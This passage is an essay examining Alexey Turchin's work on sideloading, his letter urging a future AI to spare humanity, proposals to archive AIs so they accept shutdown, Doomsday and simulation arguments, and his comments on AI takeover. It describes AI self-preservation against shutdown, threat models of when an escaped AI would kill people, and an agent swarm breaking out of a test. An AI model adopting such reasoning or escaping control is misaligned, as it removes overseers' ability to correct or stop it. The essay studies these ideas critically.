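| Brilliant insights | Whether it can write an interesting tweet | Near zero |
| Coarseness | Pages of memories written down, out of the 10,000 or so he could write | 10% |

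These are rough self-assessments. Turchin showed samples to only two friends, and he warns in *Sideloading* that people may start to talk like their own sideloads, which would make the likeness seem better than it is. He also cites a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Schwitzgebel and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-3. Experts could tell Dennett's real answers from the generated ones more often than chance, but other readers couldn't. A sideload that convinces strangers may therefore not convince people who know the original well.

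Many of the failures occur when the language model's default behavior overrides the personal files. Turchin's sideload is more vulgar and aggressive than he is and invents memories that fit that character, which he attributes to stereotypes about his age and nationality. When asked difficult questions, it can revert to an ordinary AI assistant and use knowledge he doesn't have. Sometimes it just lists relevant facts, like a search engine. Safety filters also prevent it from expressing much of what people think about sex and politics. A single answer using a million-token prompt could cost about a dollar.

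Turchin still calls sideloading the only immortality technology that worked as of 2024. He largely accepts the objection that a copy is not the person, at least for current sideloads, and ranks them above only clones among routes to immortality on whether "it will be me". He argues that nobody can settle the question yet, so people should aim for similar behavior and leave identity to future philosophers and AIs. He also compares a sideload to a new stage of life, saying that he has lost most of his childhood memories but is still the person who had that childhood.

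However, a child doesn't go on living beside the adult he becomes, while Turchin's sideload runs while he is alive. It is hard to see how his death would turn it into him. His more modest claim, that a sideload could look after his projects even if it is someone else, is easier to accept, but an executor could also do that without Turchin surviving.

Turchin also relays the argument that if you refuse consent to uploading, only hostile AIs will resurrect you. A reader replied that consenting would add some copies made by kinder AIs without preventing hostile AIs from making theirs. Turchin called this a good point but answered that if many happy copies existed, he would be less likely to find himself as a copy in pain.

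In early 2026, Turchin made a sideload of a dead friend, the Moscow transhumanist Igor Kiriluk. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes the project. Kiriluk died suddenly in 2022, and his brain is in cryonic storage. His mother agreed to the project and contributed memories, recordings and photos to an archive of about 4,000 pages. This sideload has a memory of earlier conversations and acts on its own every half hour. Its setting is a virtual paradise with a cat that Kiriluk's mother requested. It costs $110–120 a month and needs daily corrections.

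One close friend thought it captured Kiriluk's style and slang very well, but other people reacted badly. It often forgets things and keeps bringing up his unfinished PhD. A commenter argued that it almost certainly feels nothing, since a novelist can describe a character's grief without fully feeling it, and a language model may learn an even simpler way to produce the words. Turchin agreed that its reports of emotion are not evidence of real experience. He thinks the feeling comes from the human in the conversation, through empathy.

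### A letter to a young AI

All of this depends on a friendly AI, and for the case where the AI is hostile, Turchin has written it a letter, *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). He addresses it mainly to a young AI, which people might still be able to switch off. Such an AI will probably read what humans have written about AI, and Turchin worries that much of this amounts to advice on taking over the world. He wants it to find reasons for sparing people as well. He offers around 40, of five kinds:

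- Cooperation is useful. Humans supply the AI's electricity, can restart it after a failure, and know what goals they meant to give it.
- The AI may be in a simulation that tests how it treats people, and the testers may switch it off if it fails.
- "Philosophical landmines", hard problems like the one in the 2018 table, may halt an AI that goes its own way.
- All minds can join a universal deal in which people create the AI and it repays them with kindness. Aliens, later AIs and the owners of any simulation would judge from its behavior whether to trust it.
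- Human atoms are worth almost nothing to an AI that can mine the solar system.

The arithmetic behind the argument about atoms is sound. Turchin allows ten tons of space station per person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. He counts Earth's mass, 6 × 10²¹ tons, as half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, so housing humanity would take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter. The share would still be negligible at about 50 tons per person, the International Space Station's weight per crew member.

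But a young AI doesn't have a solar system's resources, and by Turchin's own account it should give a billion times more weight to avoiding a shutdown than to keeping our atoms available. He answers that killing people would be suicidal while the AI needs human power stations, and pointless once it lives in a cloud of nanobots in the ocean, where people can't hurt it. This leaves out an AI that has its own robots and power supply but that a missile could still destroy. Turchin thinks this stage would be very short or wouldn't happen at all, which assumes that the AI would develop nanotechnology quickly.

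There is also a problem that an AI that preserves humans because doing so takes few resources has a reason to choose the option that takes the fewest. A base for a small group of people would take far fewer resources than a station for everyone, and Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold the information about humans.

In his simulation argument, Turchin puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 50 percent or more. He gives a 10 percent chance that such a simulation is testing the AI's behavior, and a 10 percent chance that such a test is about violence toward its creators. Multiplying these gives 0.5 percent. He reasons that if kindness takes a millionth of the AI's resources, the expected gain is 5,000 times what the AI gives up.

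All three inputs are guesses, and the conclusion also holds only if tests that reward kindness are more likely than tests that reward something else, such as efficient paperclip production. Turchin replies that the choices aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares humanity can still kill it later, while extinction is irreversible. That is a good reason for a secure AI to wait, but a young AI that waits risks being shut down, which may end its plans just as permanently.

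Donald Hobson, commenting on an early version, pointed out that an AI that cares only about the real world has nothing to lose in a simulation, so it will act as if its world is real. Turchin's best answer is that developers may test an AI in simulation before they release it, and an AI that fails will never make any real paperclips. This gives even Hobson's AI a motive to behave, but only until it is sure of its release.

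In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler argued that an AI that knows people are just code has no compelling reason to spare them. This misses Turchin's point, which relies on the AI's fear of the testers rather than its respect for humans. Holler also criticized the letter's instruction that a benevolent AI should ignore it. He argued that code can't interpret a text as people do, which is less convincing now that language models discuss such arguments easily. His other objection, that code can't know it is benevolent, is stronger, and Turchin himself expects the letter to fail with an AI that wrongly thinks it is benevolent. Holler also doubted that any philosophical problem would stop an AI that wants to keep growing.

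A more basic objection came from the journal reviewer whose question led Turchin and colleagues to drop such messages from their 2019 paper. The reviewer argued that a superior intelligence will judge a request from an inferior one by its own standards. The letter contains a partial answer, that a superintelligence could work everything out for itself but a young AI in a race might not have time. Turchin spent a year on these ideas, and a mind 100 times faster would still need more than three days to work them out.

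An AI that did check the letter would find reasons to distrust it. Turchin includes weak arguments on purpose, hoping that at least one will work. He also declares that at least one of several statements is true, including that he is the only real player in this simulation and that he is a messenger from its owners. He says he wants to stop someone with worse intentions from exploiting such claims, but an AI that spots one bluff will probably trust the rest of the letter less.

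Turchin estimates about a 1 percent chance that this letter, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer, but he doesn't show how he got the figure. He regards the letter as a last line of defense, behind alignment and containment, and publishing it takes very few resources. He admits it could also do harm, because an AI that believes in the testers might start serving imaginary masters instead of its makers.

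By October 2024, he was stating the conclusion more boldly, at least in the title of a LessWrong post he published as avturchin, "Three main arguments that AI will save humans and one meta-argument". The letter already included a meta-level argument, that the AI should imagine every possible reason to preserve humans and act accordingly, but an AI could just as well imagine every reason to get rid of them.

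### Archiving AI models

Turchin has also proposed publicly promising AI systems that they will never be shut down completely. His March 2023 post, *The AI Shutdown Problem Solution through Commitment to Archiving and Periodic Restoration*, addresses the worry that an AI with long-term goals will resist being turned off. Under his proposal, developers would archive the AI and run it from time to time on smaller machines, with longer and longer pauses. He argues that if humanity lasts forever, the AI's total running time is infinite, so it loses nothing by accepting a pause. He makes an exception for urgent tasks, but doesn't count building paperclips as one.

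This would suit an AI that values its own existence. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips, and being run occasionally on a small computer may not help it make them, because someone else may have used all the steel. The AI also has to believe the promise. In a later comment as avturchin, Turchin said that developers should routinely bring old models back in public so that future ones will believe in the practice. He asked, "Where is Sydney?", referring to the chatbot persona that Microsoft reined in soon after its release in 2023.

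In another comment in 2026, he wrote that he "used to work on" messages to young AI and sideloading, although he had built Kiriluk's sideload earlier that year. He had wanted to put a sideload inside an advanced AI, where it could anchor the AI's values, judge its decisions and preserve something human. His attempts to attract funding for both projects failed.

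## Arguments about humanity's lifespan and his present focus

### His record on LessWrong and PhilArchive

Turchin tries out most of his ideas on LessWrong, where he posts as avturchin. He published 20 posts there between March 2023 and August 2025. By October 2025, his account had 4,456 points of karma, a running total of readers' votes. Only four of the 20 posts scored more than 20 points. The highest-scoring was a short piece from October 2024 about his disappointments with lucid dreaming (81 points), followed by one from April 2023 on what an AI would need to kill everyone (53). His posts on probability and the self do worse. One from August 2025, on whether evolution favors an ability to change subjective probabilities, scored −3. Readers still argue about these posts, and one from November 2024 on quantum immortality drew 55 comments but scored only 13.

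Turchin posts his longer manuscripts on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. They cover personal identity, stories about "glitches in the matrix", and how to survive the end of the universe. In a typical one, *Back to the Future*, he looks for a way to cure suffering that has already happened. He proposes that a future AI could make many copies of someone at the worst moment of their life and immediately relieve each copy's pain. If a copy of a person is the same person, anyone in agony would then most likely be one of the copies about to feel better. The original person's pain would last just as long, so the cure depends entirely on that premise.

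### The Doomsday argument in two versions

That scheme treats a person as a random draw from a set of copies. In the Doomsday argument, the same assumption is applied to everyone who will ever live, or to some smaller group, and used to estimate how long the group will last. Turchin distinguishes two versions of the argument.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the first in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in the 1960s and reasoned that he was seeing it at a random moment in its existence. If so, there was a 50 percent chance that the Wall was in the second half of its life and would last no longer than it had lasted so far. In general, if r is the fraction of its life that a thing has completed, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the thing's future is its past multiplied by (1/r − 1). There is a 95 percent chance that r is between 0.025 and 0.975, in which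 case the future will be between 1/39 of the past and 39 times the past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is roughly 5,100 years to 7.8 million years more.

Turchin applies the formula to a much newer group, people who reason about their own place among observers. In recent comments, avturchin dates their appearance to around 1970. The group is 56 years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50 percent chance that it will end by 2082. The 95 percent range runs from 2027 to about 4210. The median date moves two years later for every year the group survives. Turchin's *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, a draft from 2018–19, counts from 1993, when the idea began to reach a wide public, and arrives at 2043. Repeating that calculation in 2026 gives 2059.

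The second version comes from the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. It compares two hypotheses about the total number of people, a short future and a long one. If you are a random draw from N people, your chance of having any particular place in the order of births is 1/N, so an early place is less surprising if the total is small. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(long | early) = (P(long) / N_long) ÷ (P(long) / N_long + P(short) / N_short)

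Suppose known dangers leave humanity a 5 percent chance of a long future, and that future would contain 1,000 times as many observers as the short one. With N_short set to 1, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, and the denominator is 0.00005 + 0.95. The chance of a long future falls from 5 percent to about 0.005 percent.

Turchin doesn't think ordinary knowledge about risks makes the Doomsday argument redundant, because he argues that this knowledge fits two theories equally well. In the first, humanity has a 95 percent chance of going extinct within the next few millennia, but will have millions of years ahead if it survives them. In the second, extinction in that period is certain. The Doomsday argument strongly favors the second theory, so it helps resolve the small uncertainty that the evidence leaves.

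He also acknowledges what he calls a known bug, which is that the size of the update depends on how long humanity is assumed to last if it avoids extinction. If the alternative to extinction is surviving for another 100 billion years, the odds shift by a factor of around 100 million. Someone can therefore make survival look as unlikely as they like by assuming a longer future. Gott's version avoids this problem because it doesn't compare two hypotheses.

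### Objections and replies

Both versions require a reference class, the set of observers from which someone treats themselves as randomly drawn, and the answer depends on which class they choose. Turchin says he can't be a random draw from stones, animals or medieval farmers because none of them could have asked the question, so his class includes only people who think about such arguments. But he leaves out the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who analyzed a similar problem in 1801. Counting from Laplace moves the median date from 2082 to 2251.

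Turchin replies that the choice of class matters less than it seems. The human population has grown so fast that even the class of all humans gives about a 5 percent chance of extinction this century, against roughly 50 percent for his narrow class. He calls this a small difference for such a vague prediction. But it is a large difference for policy, since it moves the risk from orange to red on the color scale he published with Denkenberger.

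*The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a LessWrong post, uses history to defend the broader class of doomsday arguments. For most of the past, such arguments would have put doomsday very far in the future, at dates a layman of the time would have found believable. This makes them seem somewhat less paradoxical, but doesn't show that their forecasts are correct.

A reference class can also end without anybody dying. People might lose interest in the Doomsday argument, or someone might publish a refutation that settles the question. Turchin accepts this, and for his draft he checked whether interest was already fading. Google searches for the phrase fell from an average of 16 a month in 2008 to 7 in 2017, but scholars kept writing about it, with 20 articles between 2013 and 2018 compared with 14 between 1989 and 1994. He concluded that the class was neither growing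 exponentially nor dying out. Narrowing the class to people who worry about the Doomsday argument therefore brings its end closer, but makes that end less alarming because it need not involve human extinction.

The essayist Gwern parodied the method in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025). The argument had come up on LessWrong 44 times in 16 years, so the median forecast was 44 more mentions over the next 16 years, ending in 2041. Gwern jokingly concluded that AI is a long way off and everyone can relax. The joke works because Gott's formula does not indicate what the end of a series of mentions would mean.

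Another LessWrong post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, objects to the random draw itself. People know a lot about themselves besides being sapient, and an argument that ignores all of this can produce strange results if any of it is relevant. Turchin excludes only minds that couldn't be in his situation, and treats everything about himself that could have been different, such as his date of birth, as random to some extent.

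Turchin has tried to test Gott's formula using his own birthday. He was born on September 4, the 246th day of the year by his count, so the formula gives a median estimate of 492 days for the length of a year. That is about a third too long, which he considers rather good. But he was satisfied with the right order of magnitude, which any birthday after January 18 would have given. The test also doesn't address the disputed step, which is whether anyone's position in human history is random in the way that birthdays are spread through the year.

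The best-known technical reply is the self-indication assumption (SIA), the idea that your existence is evidence for worlds with many observers. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses this kind of reasoning to avoid the pessimistic conclusion. In the example above, the long future has 1,000 times as many observers, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000 before the early birth rank divides them by 1,000. The chance of a long future therefore returns to its original 5 percent.

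Turchin answers with an argument by the researcher Katja Grace, often called the "SIA doomsday", which uses the same assumption to argue that our extinction is likely. We see no alien civilizations, so something must stop most planets from producing one that spreads through space. This obstacle, the Great Filter, may lie in our past, if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, or in our future, if civilizations like ours usually destroy themselves. A late filter allows many more civilizations to reach our stage, and SIA favors universes with more observers like us, so it favors a late filter. In Turchin's example, the observable universe contains either a single civilization or millions that all destroy themselves, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent. SIA raises the probability of the second to about 99.9999 percent.

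In the draft, he calls this the strongest form of the argument. It works only if a weak filter behind us implies a strong one ahead, and he concedes in an unfinished note that it is less informative if the danger ahead, such as AI going wrong, is independent of how common life is. The draft also makes two claims about SIA that seem hard to reconcile. He writes that SIA loses its predictive power in a multiverse where all possible observers exist, but he prefers Grace's version because, he says, SIA is the only correct way to reason in a multiverse.

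AI does not fit well as the late filter, because an AI that killed its makers could go on to colonize space, and astronomers might see it. Turchin has concluded from this that the filter must be in the past, but in a recent comment he drew the incompatible conclusion that it is AI below the level of superintelligence. He therefore expects a fairly long period between human-level AI and superintelligence, in which bad actors use AI in wars.

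### How much credence the argument deserves

Because experts have disagreed for decades, Turchin treats the argument's validity as unsolved and assigns it a probability, which he has recently put at 30 to 40 percent. If the argument is invalid, he reasons, it provides no information, and people should return to their earlier beliefs. Someone who gives his 2082 calculation 35 percent credence and would otherwise put the risk by then at 10 percent ends up at 24 percent (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.1). This also assumes that the end of the class means a catastrophe.

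In the draft, Turchin tries to derive the credence from a poll of the literature. He counts eight authors for the argument and eleven against, which gives 0.42. He then weights the two sides by h-index, a measure of how often other scholars cite a researcher, and the figure rises to 0.74. However, he mistakenly divides the opponents' total h-index of 158 by 20 instead of 11, and the correct result is 0.62.

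He then assigns two-thirds of that probability to strong versions, which predict extinction within a few centuries, though six of the eight supporters he lists, or three-quarters, favor those versions. The two errors nearly cancel out, and correcting both changes the chance of a strong version being true from 0.49 to 0.47. The method is flawed even with correct arithmetic, because people with a refutation have more reason to publish than people who find the argument plausible, and citations for work in cosmology are weak evidence of who is right about probability theory. His list of supporters even includes Bostrom, whose position he describes as uncertain.

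Turchin says that the 2082 result matches what people already expect from AI and other dangers and adds little new information. He recommends looking for threats that could destroy any civilization, such as AI or the spread of dangerous technology to ever smaller groups, and this advice makes sense even if the Doomsday argument is worthless.

### Why a simulation would end

These arguments assume that humanity's history really happened. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues consider the possibility that it is a computer simulation, and again conclude that humanity's end is probably near.

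Turchin and his colleagues start from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, advanced civilizations don't do so, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. They add that even if humanity dies out or its descendants object to simulating people, aliens in a large enough universe may simulate creatures like us. An alien AI would have a reason to, since simulating many invented civilizations is a way to estimate how many real ones exist and how they end.

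The next step is about cost. A simulation needs to produce only what its inhabitants observe, so cheap simulations, short and centered on a few people, should outnumber detailed ones. The authors consider four kinds most likely:

- scientific simulations, which test how civilizations collapse or what sort of AI they build
- entertainment
- simulations that resurrect the dead
- simulations designed to contain as many of the world's observers as possible, so that most of them are happy

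Most of these simulations have a natural stopping point. Once the simulated people build a superintelligent AI, it will run simulations of its own, greatly increasing the load on the original computer. By then the owners will also have learned what they wanted to know. Turchin and colleagues rank overload as the most likely of ten reasons for termination and expect it within tens to hundreds of years. Other reasons include too many glitches, inhabitants finding proof that they are in a simulation, and a power cut. Only the resurrection type is safe for its inhabitants, because its owners would move them all into an afterlife before shutting it down.

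They also apply Gott's formula to the simulation's running time. If we are at a random moment in the simulation, it will probably last about as long as it already has. If our memories are false, the simulation could have begun as recently as yesterday, and then it would most likely end tomorrow.

Turchin's fellow transhumanist Danila Medvedev had objected that people inside a simulation can't conclude anything about the world outside. The paper answers with a dream in which an all-knowing alien tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is telling the truth, and if it isn't, you are dreaming it up, so you are dreaming either way. This shows that someone inside a simulation can learn that they are in one, but not that they can learn what the simulation's owners want or how much computing power they have, which the forecast of an early shutdown requires. The paper calls its conclusions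 about the owners very tentative.

In April 2025, Turchin and the economist James Miller argued in *Our Reality* that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer. An AI expanding through space will eventually meet rivals, so it simulates many evolved species up to the point where they build superintelligence, to learn what kinds they tend to build. This helps it decide how many resources to devote to weapons and what trades to expect. Miller and Turchin say this explains why we live just before superintelligence, why we see no aliens and why nobody prevents our suffering, to which the simulation's owner is indifferent. They predict that the simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to an AI or make sure they never build one, but nobody inside could report the result.

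The post scored 21 points from 54 votes and drew 65 comments. One reader found it far more convincing than any earlier simulation argument because it finally supplied a motive. Others disputed the motive. One wrote that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that an AI could predict our AI from much simpler models, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. The reply was that we don't know our world is simulated in such detail, since a tree in a dream can fool the dreamer. Another commenter pointed out that dreams and video games are full of visible shortcuts, and that physicists haven't found any in nature. A reader also said that, to prepare to fight an unknown superintelligence, they would rather build weapons and study game theory.

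Someone else saw no reason for the owner to be a paperclip maximizer, because an AI with good values would want the same information. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had tweeted much the same idea, but he called it a big pile of assumptions and said he would act the same way whether or not it was true. Miller and Turchin list eight ways they could be wrong, including that we are not in a simulation and that humans won't build a paperclip maximizer.

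Miles's point about action is the most damaging, since a hypothesis that changes nobody's behavior hardly needs an answer. But Miller and Turchin did act on the hypothesis. In July 2025, they wrote *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an appeal to the simulation's owner to keep it running.

### Robots, swarms and his present work

In his most popular recent post on AI danger, from April 2023, Turchin argued that an AI needs robotic infrastructure before it can kill everyone, though not necessarily nanotechnology. Today's power stations and factories can't run without people, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. It would first have to build robots that can build more robots, or keep some humans as slaves. He adds that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources at once, and each task interferes with the others. He thinks an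 AI allied with a power-hungry billionaire would have an easier time.

His letter to a future AI dismisses the stage when an AI no longer needs people but they can still destroy it. That stage is harder to dismiss if ordinary robots are enough to replace people, and it is when an AI would have the most reason to attack.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Turchin commented that the swarm hacked more efficiently than any previous model, so it was more intelligent than any previous AI and had improved itself without control. Neither conclusion follows, because hacking skill is only one part of intelligence, and a group can outperform each of its members without any member improving. The evaluation group METR, which investigated the agents in August 2026, described them sharing information and collaborating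 on the attack. This is serious, but it doesn't require the underlying models to have improved.

He worries about what comes next whether or not that reading is right. OpenAI could learn from the episode and build powerful new systems by giving another swarm a different goal. Dormant "seeds" of rogue agents may survive on the internet, and he asked whether the AI systems that helped investigators read the transcripts could pick up the swarm's behavior. He expects AI companies to earn much of their income by protecting people against leaked agents, a version of the safety service that he, Denkenberger and Green favored in 2019, but these protectors could also be compromised.

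Turchin has also defended a plan to warn aliens about the AI that humans may build, although he still thinks aliens might send us malicious code. The signal would really be meant for an AI on Earth, which couldn't be sure that nobody had heard it. He compares it to shouting through an open window that Jack is in the room and about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether there are police outside.

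Most of his 2026 writing is short comments like these, on rogue agents, the Great Filter and the Doomsday argument. He has no funding for the letter or for sideloading, but he has continued sideloading on a small scale with the model of Igor Kiriluk. He also offers the technique to other researchers for experiments on the ethics of uploading.
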